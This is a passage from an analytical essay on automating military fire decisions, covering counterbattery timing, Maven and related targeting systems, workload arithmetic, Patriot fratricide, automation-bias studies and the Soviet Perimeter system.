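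Units can also reduce the number of points at which a mission stops for a human decision. AFATDS operators can set which kinds of mission the software holds for a decision and which it forwards. Combined with a quickfire channel from the radar to the battery, these settings can let a request reach the battery with few such stops. The first person to consider it may then be a soldier in the fire direction centre, who probably knows less about the target's surroundings than the fires cell does.

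In the second part of her Lieber Institute analysis, Ezekannagha argues that operators must be able to edit the fire commands a system produces. If they can only accept them, she thinks the system is effectively making the decision, even when a person formally approves it. She also wants units to check the stored information on a schedule, name the people responsible for it and state who may change the limits built into the software. These measures would add little time to a fire mission, because most of the work happens beforehand.

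### Aiming, firing and flight

Software in the fire direction centre calculates a bearing, an elevation and a propellant charge from the target's position and height, the gun's position, the weather and the type of shell. The crew then loads and fires the gun, although some modern howitzers have automatic loaders.

If the barrel points one thousandth of a radian to the side, the shell lands 20 metres off at a range of 20 kilometres. Outdated weather data can cause a larger error, since wind pushes the shell for the whole flight. These errors add to the target location error, which can itself cause a miss even when the gun is aimed perfectly.

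The systems also have to exchange data without somebody retyping it. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Fires in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2023) gives the example of ATTACKS, a program that converts targeting data from the format Western air forces use into the one field artillery uses. The program removes a delay and a chance to mistype a coordinate, but it makes no decision about the target.

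Nobody can call back an ordinary shell after launch. A satellite-guided rocket steers towards the coordinates it received, whether or not the enemy is still there. Radar can track outgoing shells and estimate where they landed, but somebody has to look at the target to learn whether the gun was there.

### Maven, TITAN and ASTARTE

Ezekannagha examines three newer American systems that use artificial intelligence to speed up different parts of this chain. Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors, including satellites, and ranks possible targets. It also fills in much of the information staff need to approve a strike and helps them assess the damage afterwards. Maven is best suited to proactive counterfire, because there is usually time to gather images before the enemy fires. It has also reduced the number of staff needed, but that does not necessarily speed up the reply to a single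 gun.

TITAN (Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node) is a ground station built by the software company Palantir. It can combine a location from the Q-53 radar with reports from satellites, aircraft and ground sensors, and present the result as a recommendation with a confidence level. Ezekannagha considers it more closely tied to the use of weapons than Maven, especially in reactive counterfire. TITAN could show, for instance, that a firing point lies beside a school, but it could confirm that the gun was still there only if one of its sensors had observed the place since the shot.

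Of the three, ASTARTE (Air Space Total Awareness for Rapid Tactical Execution) deals most directly with the airspace check, a delay that affects every shot. The system comes from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It gathers information from existing command systems into a live picture of the airspace, predicts how aircraft will use it and warns firing units of conflicts.

Ezekannagha concludes that none of these systems "pushes the fire button". But Maven can send its nominations to fire-control systems as well as show them to operators, so how much a person examines depends partly on how a unit sets up the receiving software. She relies largely on statements by the Army, DARPA and the developers, and doesn't give a figure for how many seconds any of the three systems saves in counterfire.

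### Next Generation Command and Control

The Army is also trying to replace its headquarters' separate networks and programs with a shared system called Next Generation Command and Control, which has many uses, including fire missions. In July 2025 the Army awarded the defence company Anduril a contract worth almost $100 million to supply a prototype to the 4th Infantry Division. That September the division used the prototype to send live fire missions to howitzers at Fort Carson, Colorado, and exercises continued into 2026.

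An internal Army memo from the same September rated an early version "very high risk". It warned that the Army could not control which users saw what, or verify that the software was secure. After the memo became public, officials said they had dealt with the problems. An intruder who could alter a coordinate or delete a protected area might redirect return fire without access to the gun.

The exercises show that the prototype can send a mission from a headquarters to a gun. But a home training range is much easier than a battlefield, where the enemy jams radios and many requests compete for the same batteries. Soldiers also still ordered and fired the live missions, so the exercises did not show automatic return fire.

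### When a faster reply helps

Whether saving a few seconds matters depends on the displacement time, which is how long an enemy gun stays at its firing point after it has fired. Suppose the whole response takes three minutes, and removing the approval step cuts it to two and a half. If enemy guns leave at times spread evenly between *a* and *b* minutes, a response that takes *T* minutes arrives before they leave in this share of cases:

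(*b* − *T*) ÷ (*b* − *a*)

The formula applies when *T* lies between *a* and *b*. The response always arrives in time if *T* is less than *a*, and never does if *T* is greater than *b*. The table gives the results for three kinds of enemy, and also for a much faster response of one and a half minutes. All the figures are assumptions.

| Enemy guns leave after | 3-minute response | 2.5-minute response | 1.5-minute response |
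|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 minutes | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 67% | 83% | 100% |
| 10 to 20 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Removing approval helps against guns that leave after two to five minutes. It doesn't help against the quickest crews, who leave before return fire arrives even without the approval step, or the slowest, who are still there even with it. If the flight took a minute, the army would have to complete everything before launch in 30 seconds to catch half of the quickest crews.

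The result also depends on how long the crew keeps firing after the radar detects its first shell. A quick crew that fires for another minute leaves two to three minutes after detection. The three-minute response still arrives too late, but the two-and-a-half-minute one now catches the crew half the time. Crews can avoid this added risk by firing fewer rounds before they move.

Return fire that arrives in time can still miss, because the location may be wrong or the shell may be inaccurate. If the fire arrives half a minute after a truck has driven off at 30 kilometres an hour, the truck is 250 metres away, and a large salvo might still reach it.

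Saving half a minute in the airspace check speeds up return fire as much as saving half a minute by removing approval, so an army can often get the same improvement and keep human approval. The Australian Army Research Centre's essay similarly argues that artificial intelligence should speed up the slow parts of targeting rather than replace them. The case for removing approval is stronger once the other steps are fast, since approval then makes up most of the remaining delay.

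### Response times in Ukraine

Researchers from RUSI, a defence institute in London, reported in 2022 that Russian artillery could hit a Ukrainian position within about three to five minutes of a drone finding it. Without a drone, the response took much longer. According to press reports, GIS Arta, a Ukrainian program that shares targets among nearby units and helps choose which one should fire, cut the process from about 20 minutes to one.

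These figures are hard to compare. The Russian figure covers the time from detection to impact and comes largely from Ukrainian officers who had been under fire. The Ukrainian figure comes from people who built or used the program, and seems to cover only the time needed to assign a target, not the shell's flight. Neither comes from a controlled test. Still, they suggest that much of the delay came from passing information between people, which software can reduce while leaving the decision to fire with an officer.

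A response of three to five minutes is too slow to hit the best modern howitzers before they move. Sweden's Archer, a truck-mounted gun that its crew operates from the cab, can start to leave about half a minute after its last shot, according to its maker. A towed gun takes longer because soldiers have to fold its legs and hitch it to a vehicle.

Drones have since become another threat to gun crews. Russian units have used the Lancet, a small winged drone that dives onto its target and explodes, against many Ukrainian howitzers. Ukrainian units hunt Russian guns with cheap drones that a pilot steers through a camera. Because both sides watch the roads with drones, their crews often keep single guns dug in under cover and move them less than artillery doctrine recommends.

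A drone is much slower than a shell. At 100 kilometres an hour it needs six minutes to fly ten kilometres, so almost any crew that leaves promptly will be gone before it arrives. But it can search around the firing point, follow the tyre tracks and attack the gun in its next hiding place. A drone already circling overhead may reach the gun in seconds. Jamming, bad weather and short battery life limit this method.

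Counter-battery fire by drone therefore depends less on saving seconds on approval. It also usually gives the pilot a view of the target just before the strike, unlike a shell aimed at a location found by radar. That advantage shrinks if onboard software takes over the final approach, as it now can on some drones when jamming cuts the pilot's link.

### Vehicles that detect a shot

At close range, the machine's part of the response takes only a few seconds. The U.S. military bought the Boomerang gunshot detector for vehicles in Iraq because crews often could not tell over the engine noise where a shot had come from. The device announces the direction. Engineers can connect such a detector to a remote weapon station, a gun on the roof that a soldier aims and fires from inside using a camera. When the system detects a shot, the gun turns towards the source.

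The gunner then has to find the shooter on the screen and decide whether to fire. A bearing alone is not enough to aim by, because an error of three degrees points the gun 21 metres to one side of a shooter 400 metres away. In a town, that could be another building. Somebody at a nearby window may also look suspicious just because the camera has swung towards them.

Turning the gun might take two seconds and the bullet's flight less than one, so the gunner's search and decision can easily be the longest part of the response. Removing that decision would save a larger share of the time than it would in artillery, where the shell's flight alone takes a minute. It would also remove the only step in which someone distinguishes the shooter from everyone else in the same direction.

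No fielded vehicle system appears to have been publicly confirmed to return fire without a person's approval. Trophy, an Israeli system that protects tanks, has hardware close to what this would require. When its radar detects an incoming missile, it launches an interceptor automatically because the crew would have no time to react. It also calculates where the missile came from and gives that location to the crew, who decide whether to shoot back.

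The best-known disputed case is the SGR-A1, a fixed sentry gun that South Korea developed for its border with the North. Reports have disagreed for years about whether it has a mode that fires without an operator. The gun detects people approaching the border, so even in such a mode it would not be responding to an attack.

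## What automatic response does to a commander's time

A faster reply can catch more guns without giving the commander any more time. The argument that automation does save time is roughly that rules written beforehand can handle the urgent, repetitive work of responding to fire, which frees people's attention for decisions that need judgement.

### The case for automating the reply

The urgency is clearest in reactive counterfire, where staff have only minutes to find a target, check it and decide whether to strike, as Ezekannagha notes in her Lieber Institute analysis. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (2018), by a NATO research group, goes further for cyber defence, arguing that reactions to an attack must start at the speed of the systems under attack because no specialist will be on hand.

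Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in a March 2026 interview that before software like Maven existed, staff spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes the interview. The figures are an impression rather than a measurement, but if they are roughly right, halving the time spent on collection would leave about 17 times as much for analysis, provided the workload stayed the same.

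*A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* (Booker and Musman, 2020) describes how a machine could apply decisions that people made earlier. People first state how they weigh the risks, costs and benefits of different outcomes. During an attack, software uses a simulation of the network to choose a response that fits those preferences, despite having incomplete information about what the attacker has done.

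Jules Hurst writes in the Modern War Institute collection that software for sorting satellite images "frees human analysts for higher-level tasks". Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, think well-designed automation in nuclear operations could "buy more time for decision-makers in a crisis", but warn that people may surrender their judgement to it.

Most of these writers discuss something more modest than a gun that fires by itself. Hurst writes about image analysis, and Ezekannagha about software that prepares a decision for an officer. The full argument for automatic return fire combines their premises and applies them to the decision to fire, which they leave to a person.

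The urgency of a response also depends on how soon the enemy gun will leave, and responding often takes the staff's attention rather than the commander's. A division commander rarely looks at individual radar reports, because the fires cell handles them under guidance the commander has already approved. Delegation has therefore already saved the division commander most of the time that automation could save. Automation helps the officer in the fires cell more, as it does the commander of a small base who has to deal with incoming fire and everything else at once.

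### Twenty alerts an hour

A simple queue shows how much time such an officer might gain. Suppose alerts arrive at random, 20 an hour on average, and the officer deals with them one at a time in order of arrival. Each takes two minutes on average, with many quick ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution, in technical terms). If λ is the number of alerts per minute and *s* is the average handling time in minutes, the average time from an alert's arrival to the officer's decision is

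*s* ÷ (1 − λ*s*)

The product λ*s* is the share of time the officer is busy. Here it is ⅓ × 2, or 67 per cent, and the formula gives six minutes. Four of those minutes are waiting, even though the officer is idle for a third of the time, because alerts sometimes arrive close together and the officer cannot save up idle minutes for them.

Now suppose software answers 15 of the 20 alerts. The result depends on which five it leaves.

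| Who handles the alerts | Alerts reaching the officer per hour | Minutes needed for each | Share of time busy | Average time from alert to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer handles all 20 | 20 | 2 | 67% | 6 minutes |
| Software handles 15, and the rest are typical | 5 | 2 | 17% | 2.4 minutes |
| Software handles 15, and the rest are hard | 5 | 5 | 42% | 8.6 minutes |

The bottom row is the most realistic, because an army would automate the easy cases first. The officer seems slower with automation because the row compares a mix of easy and hard cases beforehand with only the hard cases afterward.

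For a fair comparison, suppose that 15 of the original 20 alerts took one minute each and the other five took five minutes, which still averages two. A long case holds up everything behind it, so the average wait depends on the squares of the handling times:

λ*q* ÷ (2 × (1 − λ*s*))

Here *q* is the average squared handling time. For this mixture, *q* is 14, compared with 8 when all the alerts are of one kind, and the average wait is seven minutes. A hard alert therefore took 12 minutes before automation and takes 8.6 minutes after it.

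The officer also gets longer stretches without interruption. The average idle spell lasts three minutes when all 20 alerts reach the officer and 12 minutes when only five do. The length of these spells may matter more than the total amount of free time to someone trying to think about tomorrow's battle.

Handling the hard alerts first, without automation, would speed them up almost as much as automation would. They would take nine minutes on average, but the routine alerts would take 13 minutes each, and by then many of the guns would have moved. This gives some support to automating routine replies, at least when there are too many for one officer and the enemy moves quickly.

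These figures are based on assumed handling times, and real fire comes in bursts, which would make the waits longer. They also leave out the work of writing the rules and watching the machine, and they assume that automatic replies create no new alerts.

### Writing the rules beforehand

Somebody has to decide in advance what the machine may do. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a formal way to do this, called an advance control directive. The idea comes from medicine, where people can record which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide.

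Under Devitt's proposal, a commander would work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational specialists. They would slow down events that happen too fast for people to follow and examine each decision. The resulting document would state which missions the machine may carry out and under what conditions, how much risk the commander accepts, who is responsible for each function and what records the machine must keep. An order to a machine has to cover many more possibilities than an order to a human subordinate, who can interpret short instructions.

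Devitt expects this to relieve commanders of some of the burden of deciding in real time. But the preparation also takes time, and Devitt lists the patience to "endure many hours in simulation" among the qualities such a commander would need. Suppose six people spend 20 hours each on a directive that saves one minute per routine alert. That is 7,200 minutes of work, so the directive has to handle 7,200 alerts before it saves any time overall. At 15 routine alerts an hour, that would take 20 days of continuous fire.

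Moving work to before the battle may still make sense, even if the total increases, because an hour lost during a battle usually matters more than an hour spent planning beforehand. The benefit shrinks if the rules, like the radar's zones, need frequent changes during the fighting. In the queue example, automation saves the officer 15 minutes of work an hour, so spending 15 minutes an hour updating the rules would cancel out the time saved.

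The evidence from medicine is also discouraging. Devitt reports that advance care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but that a large body of evidence fails to link them to the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few conversations beforehand are deep enough to cover what happens. Devitt replies that an army can limit a machine to a few functions and that the machine will keep to the agreement. Limiting its functions does help, but its consistency helps less, because changing circumstances undermined the medical directives, and a machine that keeps to the agreement despite such changes could make that problem worse.

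Devitt leaves open whether the officers who prepare directives would also command in the field. If not, the field commander has to learn what the machine will do before relying on it. Devitt thinks senior commanders would need at least a summary of its main decision points, since they would accept ultimate responsibility for its use.

### Watching the machine

A supervisor who can stop the machine has to give it some attention. If the officer in the queue example spends half a minute looking at each of the 15 automatic replies, the officer is busy 54 per cent of the time instead of 42, and a hard alert takes 9.7 minutes instead of 8.6. Interruptions also return to 20 an hour, so the average idle spell falls back to three minutes. If each look takes a full minute, the officer is as busy as before automation.

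An officer can avoid this work by not looking, and Devitt describes how that might happen. People who watch a machine make decisions faster than they can follow may lose the sense that they are in charge, and may avoid stepping in even when things go badly, for fear of being blamed. If the machine rarely does anything, their attention may wander instead.

American Patriot crews faced a version of this problem during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Bertuccelli (2004) lists three incidents in less than two weeks. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both of its crew. Two days later, a Patriot radar illuminated an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar but injured no one. On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

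MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that Patriot mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy missile in both shootdowns. Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches in the campaign, so about one in five hit an allied aircraft. Eleven launches are too few for a reliable error rate, but the losses were serious enough that the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked for a study of the crews' performance.

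Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe a chain of failures in which the automatic tracking and the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft both went wrong, and units habitually left Patriot on its automated settings. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, also blamed a mixture of human and machine failures in a 2017 paper for CNAS, a Washington think tank. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever power the crew formally has.

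According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had spent 12 years training the officers who control Patriot's fire to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and in that time they had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air. Automation had taken over much of the routine work, but the crews did not use the spare attention to understand the airspace better, because their training had not prepared them to. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* likewise says that the crews "did what they had been trained to do". An Army research team recommended finding ways to give operators effective control and reconsidering how much expertise they need.

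Patriot did well at the task it was built for. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called its missile defence in Iraq a "substantial success", SpaceNews reports, so Patriot isn't evidence against all automation. It does suggest that people get worse at decisions they rarely make, and that an army has to spend time on training to prevent this. Officers in a fires cell could lose skill in the same way if software answered nearly every mortar, because they would see only the unusual cases, without the practice that ordinary ones used to give them.

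### How people respond to a machine's advice

Supervision also fails when people accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is called automation bias. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Either error can waste the time automation saves, because the officer makes a bad decision quickly or redoes work the software did correctly.

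Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, they received advice, supposedly from either software or a human analyst, and could change their minds. The advice was right or wrong at random.

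Participants who knew least about artificial intelligence had a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after advice from software. The chance rose to 25 per cent among those with moderate knowledge and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Some of the advice was right, so these figures measure how often people deferred to the software, not how often they made mistakes.

People also switched more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points when the advice came from software. The difference is small, but it is a problem for any plan that gives the easy cases to machines and the hard ones to people, because an officer handling only hard cases may rely more on the software's suggestion in each one. Hurst makes the related point that thinking machines increase the need for human judgement.

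The general public may be a poor guide to how soldiers behave. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same test in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with advice from software, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the comparison group. When only rounds with wrong advice were counted, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

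Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they were told it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they were told it was still in testing. Members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the cadets' better results, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, with 77 per cent correct in the practice rounds compared with the public's 52 per cent.

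The paper's figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. It reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. But the cadets' total of 516 rounds is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they would have received software advice, so the 44.4 per cent probably includes cadets who had already given the right answer and kept it when the software agreed. If so, the true rate of aversion is much lower.

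Neither experiment closely resembles an officer supervising automatic fire. The advice was wrong about half the time, whereas an army would use only software that was usually right. That difference matters because a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The experiments also tested only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they noticed a danger the machine had failed to report, and noticing such dangers was the more important task for anyone supervising Patriot.

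Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Earlier attitude surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow found some military respondents willing to trust artificial intelligence in principle but cautious about using it without oversight. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have timed working commanders with and without automated aids, or recorded what they did with any time they saved.

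### Twenty people in place of 2,000

The best-known figure for what automation saves comes from a series of exercises by the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the corps developed Maven. Her team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one exercise in June 2023. She reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

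If the 20-person cell and the 2,000-person cell handled the same number of targets in a day, the smaller one spent 99 per cent less staff time on each target. But the comparison doesn't measure how long each target took from start to finish, or how much of the work fell to the commander. A commander who has to approve 50 strikes a day has 50 decisions to make, whether 20 people or 2,000 prepared them.

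Probasco's factor of 100 is the ratio between the sizes of two targeting staffs that performed the same, but Kahn and colleagues cite Probasco as saying that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, said on a podcast that the system let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the people, according to Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*. Planning a whole operation is a different job from running a targeting cell, so the two staffing figures may both be right.

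The comparison is rough even as a measure of staff, because it matches an exercise against practice targets with a war. The 2,000 seem to include people who supported the cell from outside, while the 20 do not include the many people who built and maintained the software. At least 21 companies took part. Some soldiers using Maven also helped maintain it. They told Probasco's team that changing weather had made one of its algorithms less accurate, and that they had worked with the developers to improve it.

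Army leaders also plan to spend the time Maven saves on more targets. According to Probasco, they hope firing units can make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes the goal as helping "a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour". One commander making all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each. If a cell of 20 divided them equally, each person would have 72 seconds for each decision, with no breaks and no one checking anyone else's work.

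Something similar seems to have happened in the American war with Iran in 2026. CSIS reports that Maven helped U.S. forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was previously possible. That is one every 86 seconds, although staff had probably prepared many of the targets in advance. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures in Al-Monitor (2026). Kahn and colleagues cite press reports that information reached senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it once took. Commanders can therefore act sooner, but decisions also reach them faster.

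CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or judgement. The public has little means of checking this because the Pentagon declined to comment on how the system performed in Iran. Al-Monitor, citing media reports, says that the targets on the first day included a school in a building that had once belonged to a military complex. Iran said the strike killed 168 children. It is not publicly known whether Maven played any part in choosing that target or whether more time would have prevented the strike. But commanders could use any time saved for work such as checking whether a building's use has changed, if they did not use it for more strikes.

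This does not make Maven a failure, since a commander at war may well prefer ten times as many strikes to a less busy headquarters. But more strikes are a gain in output, and the freed-time argument was that automation would give commanders more time.

### When the reply creates more work

An automatic shot can also give the officer new decisions. Suppose software fires six rounds in response to a mortar at night. The enemy has radars too, so the officer may have to decide whether the battery should move before return fire arrives. Somebody has to find out what the rounds hit. If they landed near a village or close to a neighbouring unit, people will soon call headquarters for an explanation, and the commander may have to choose between apologising, investigating and preparing for a larger attack.

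A shot that an officer approves can have the same consequences, so only the additional consequences should be attributed to automation. These come from shots that an officer would have refused, delayed or made smaller. In the queue example, if the 15 automatic replies create just two extra hard cases an hour, the benefit disappears, and a hard alert takes 12 minutes, as it did before automation. With three extra cases it takes 15 minutes, and the officer is as busy as when all 20 alerts came to the same desk.

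The enemy may also automate, and each side's faster replies then give the other less time. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) predicts that this will push armies to hand over still more decisions to machines. If quicker exchanges doubled the number of hard cases from five an hour to ten, each would take half an hour from arrival to decision. At 12 an hour the officer would have no spare time, and the queue would keep growing until the fighting slowed or somebody else took over part of the work.

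Extra staff can help with hard cases that a fires cell can handle, such as deciding whether a blurred radar track is a rocket. They help less with deciding whether to apologise for a strike or prepare for a wider battle, because usually only the commander or someone more senior can make that decision.

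## Automatic retaliation in nuclear and cyber conflict

Automatic return fire might free an officer's attention, but only by firing immediately. Some people who worked on Soviet nuclear forces claimed that Perimeter, a Soviet command system also known as the Dead Hand, instead allowed leaders to wait. If retaliation was certain, they argued, leaders could delay acting without losing the chance to retaliate.

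### How Perimeter reportedly worked

In the late 1970s Soviet leaders began to fear a nuclear strike that would kill them before they could order retaliation. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Dead Hand, told Daily Kos (2009) that this fear grew as NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party defence official, thought the Pershings could only be meant for the leadership in Moscow, since they could not reach most Soviet missiles. His remarks are in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon based on interviews with former Soviet officials.

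Accounts of the system differ. Horowitz and colleagues piece together this sequence from interviews and press reports:

1. The leadership switches Perimeter on during a crisis.
2. Sensors monitor Soviet territory for the light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure of a nuclear explosion.
3. If they detect one, the system checks for communications with the General Staff, the military's central headquarters.
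4. If no order to halt arrives within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, authority to launch passes to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. The officers launch command rockets, which fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missiles in their silos.

The command rockets were a backup for radio and cable links that an attack might cut. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said their silos could withstand 240 kilograms of pressure per square centimetre, compared with just over 100 for ordinary missile silos. Headquarters could also launch the rockets by direct order, without using the sensors.

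In this version, a machine gives officers the authority to launch but does not launch the weapons itself. The officers could refuse, but they would have few grounds for doing so. They would know that nuclear weapons had exploded and that Moscow was silent, and probably little else.

### What former officials disagree about

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) made the system widely known in the West. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, drew attention to a test on 13 November 1984 in which the Soviet Union fired two long-range missiles 40 minutes apart. The first apparently carried the order that launched the second. The day after Blair's piece was published, *The Independent* reported that other specialists found his theory unlikely but by no means impossible.

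The test is good evidence that the command rockets worked, but it does not show what would have launched them in a war. Blair wrote that the arsenal could launch automatically if the top commanders were dead. Korobushin had told John Hines much the same in December 1992, saying there was "no need for anyone to push a button". When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set the system off, Korobushin replied that it was switched off and would be activated only in a crisis.

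Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, gave Hines a different account nine months later. He said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, and that his director and a senior party official had approved it. According to Surikov, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, who is the main source for the claim that a fully automatic system existed. Surikov said the trigger "was never realized".

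*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) includes testimony from General Andrian Danilevich, who said the Soviets had explored automatic triggers, considered them too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped development. Several other interviewees said the trigger was in service, but only for crises.

These accounts fit together if the command rockets entered service and the fully automatic trigger did not. Korobushin may have been describing the design rather than the finished system, but the evidence is too weak to settle this. The records of his and Surikov's interviews come from notes, and Kataev took part in Korobushin's interview. Burr and Savranskaya also warn that memories fade and people recall selectively. Hines's doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), uses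 the same interviews, so it does not count as a second source.

Perimeter's current state is also unclear. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Vladimir Putin had urged officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control, but it attributed claims about Perimeter's automatic launches to earlier reports.

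### The claim that Perimeter gave leaders time

The two named witnesses for this claim are Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, and Alexander Zheleznyakov, who had worked in the Soviet space industry. Both spoke to the journalist Nicholas Thompson for a 2009 WIRED article. Yarynich said that leaders who received an unclear warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, then switch it off if the warning proved false and no bombs landed. Zheleznyakov said Perimeter was meant to calm people who wanted to launch at once, since there would be revenge whatever happened.

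A little arithmetic shows why this might work. Let *p* be the leader's estimate of the chance that a warning is real, and *s* the chance that the country could still retaliate after waiting for the bombs to land. Suppose the leader considers launching on a false alarm exactly as bad as suffering a real attack and being unable to reply. Launching immediately then makes sense only if *p*(1 − *s*) is greater than 1 − *p*, which means that *p* must be greater than

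1 ÷ (2 − *s*)

If waiting would certainly destroy the ability to retaliate, *s* is 0 and the leader would launch if the warning was more likely real than false. If *s* is 0.9, the leader would need to be 91 per cent sure the warning was real. Most people would think starting a nuclear war by mistake is much worse than failing to retaliate, which would raise both thresholds.

Perimeter could raise *s* only by making the order more likely to arrive. The missiles also had to survive, and Surikov told Hines that well-informed Soviet leaders doubted that their forces could absorb an attack and respond effectively. If the order had a 95 per cent chance of arriving but enough missiles had only a 40 per cent chance of surviving, *s* would be 0.38 and the threshold about 62 per cent.

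The calculation also leaves out another reason for launching early, which is to destroy the enemy's missiles before they can be launched. Surikov said the basic Soviet position was to strike first, mainly because of those doubts about surviving an attack. Launching during an American attack was a much less attractive fallback, because the United States would already have launched missiles of its own. Guaranteed retaliation would ease the doubts, but it would not reduce the damage those missiles did.

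Korobushin, who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, said their main purpose was to allow a launch as soon as the Soviet Union detected an American attack. His account does not support the claim that Perimeter let leaders wait out a warning. The claim makes sense, and two people close to the system made it, but neither was a leader who would have had to make the decision. There seems to be no public record of a Soviet leader switching Perimeter on and then waiting.

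### Launch on warning and the 1983 false alarm

Launch on warning means firing missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. According to Korobushin, Soviet satellites could detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact, but commanders did not consider it confirmed until radar tracked the missiles about 14 minutes before the first one landed. An order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to the launch sites, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. That left the leadership a little under 13 minutes to decide.

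Automation does give leaders more time to decide here. If sending the order had taken five minutes instead of 13 seconds, they would have had only about eight minutes. Horowitz and colleagues likewise argue that shortening the steps after a decision can leave more time to weigh unclear information before it, but that fewer steps can also mean fewer safeguards if the order is a mistake.

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre when the satellite system reported five American missiles. A siren sounded, a red screen flashed "launch", and the computer gave the report its highest level of confidence. Petrov's job was to alert the leadership, not to launch missiles. He put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and reported a malfunction. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off clouds.

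A machine that launched on the satellite report alone would have started a nuclear war. Requiring a higher confidence score would not have helped, because the score was already at the top of the scale. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the screen should have shown the flash the satellite had detected instead of a conclusion about what it meant. The officer would have needed longer to interpret the flash, but would have been less likely to trust the machine too much.

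Perimeter as Yarynich described it would not have triggered a launch during Petrov's false alarm, because nothing exploded. The system could not have influenced Petrov, since its two-missile test came more than a year later, but the false alarm supports the reasoning behind it. An explosion on a country's own soil is much harder to mistake than a distant launch, and after waiting half an hour, the Soviets would have known the attack was not real.

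Explosion sensors can still mislead, because the explosion could be an accident or an attack by someone other than the United States. If communications with Moscow failed at the same time, both of Perimeter's conditions would be met without an American attack, and the duty officers would be the last safeguard.

### Threats that nobody can withdraw

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, explained in the 1960s why people might gain by giving up their freedom to choose. A threat of nuclear retaliation is hard to believe if carrying it out would bring no benefit once deterrence had failed, because the enemy may expect the survivors to hold back. The threat is more believable if the survivors cannot hold back.

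Herman Kahn, another American strategist, illustrated this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve. If the other driver sees this, he has to swerve to avoid a crash. If he doesn't see it, or has thrown out his own wheel, they crash.

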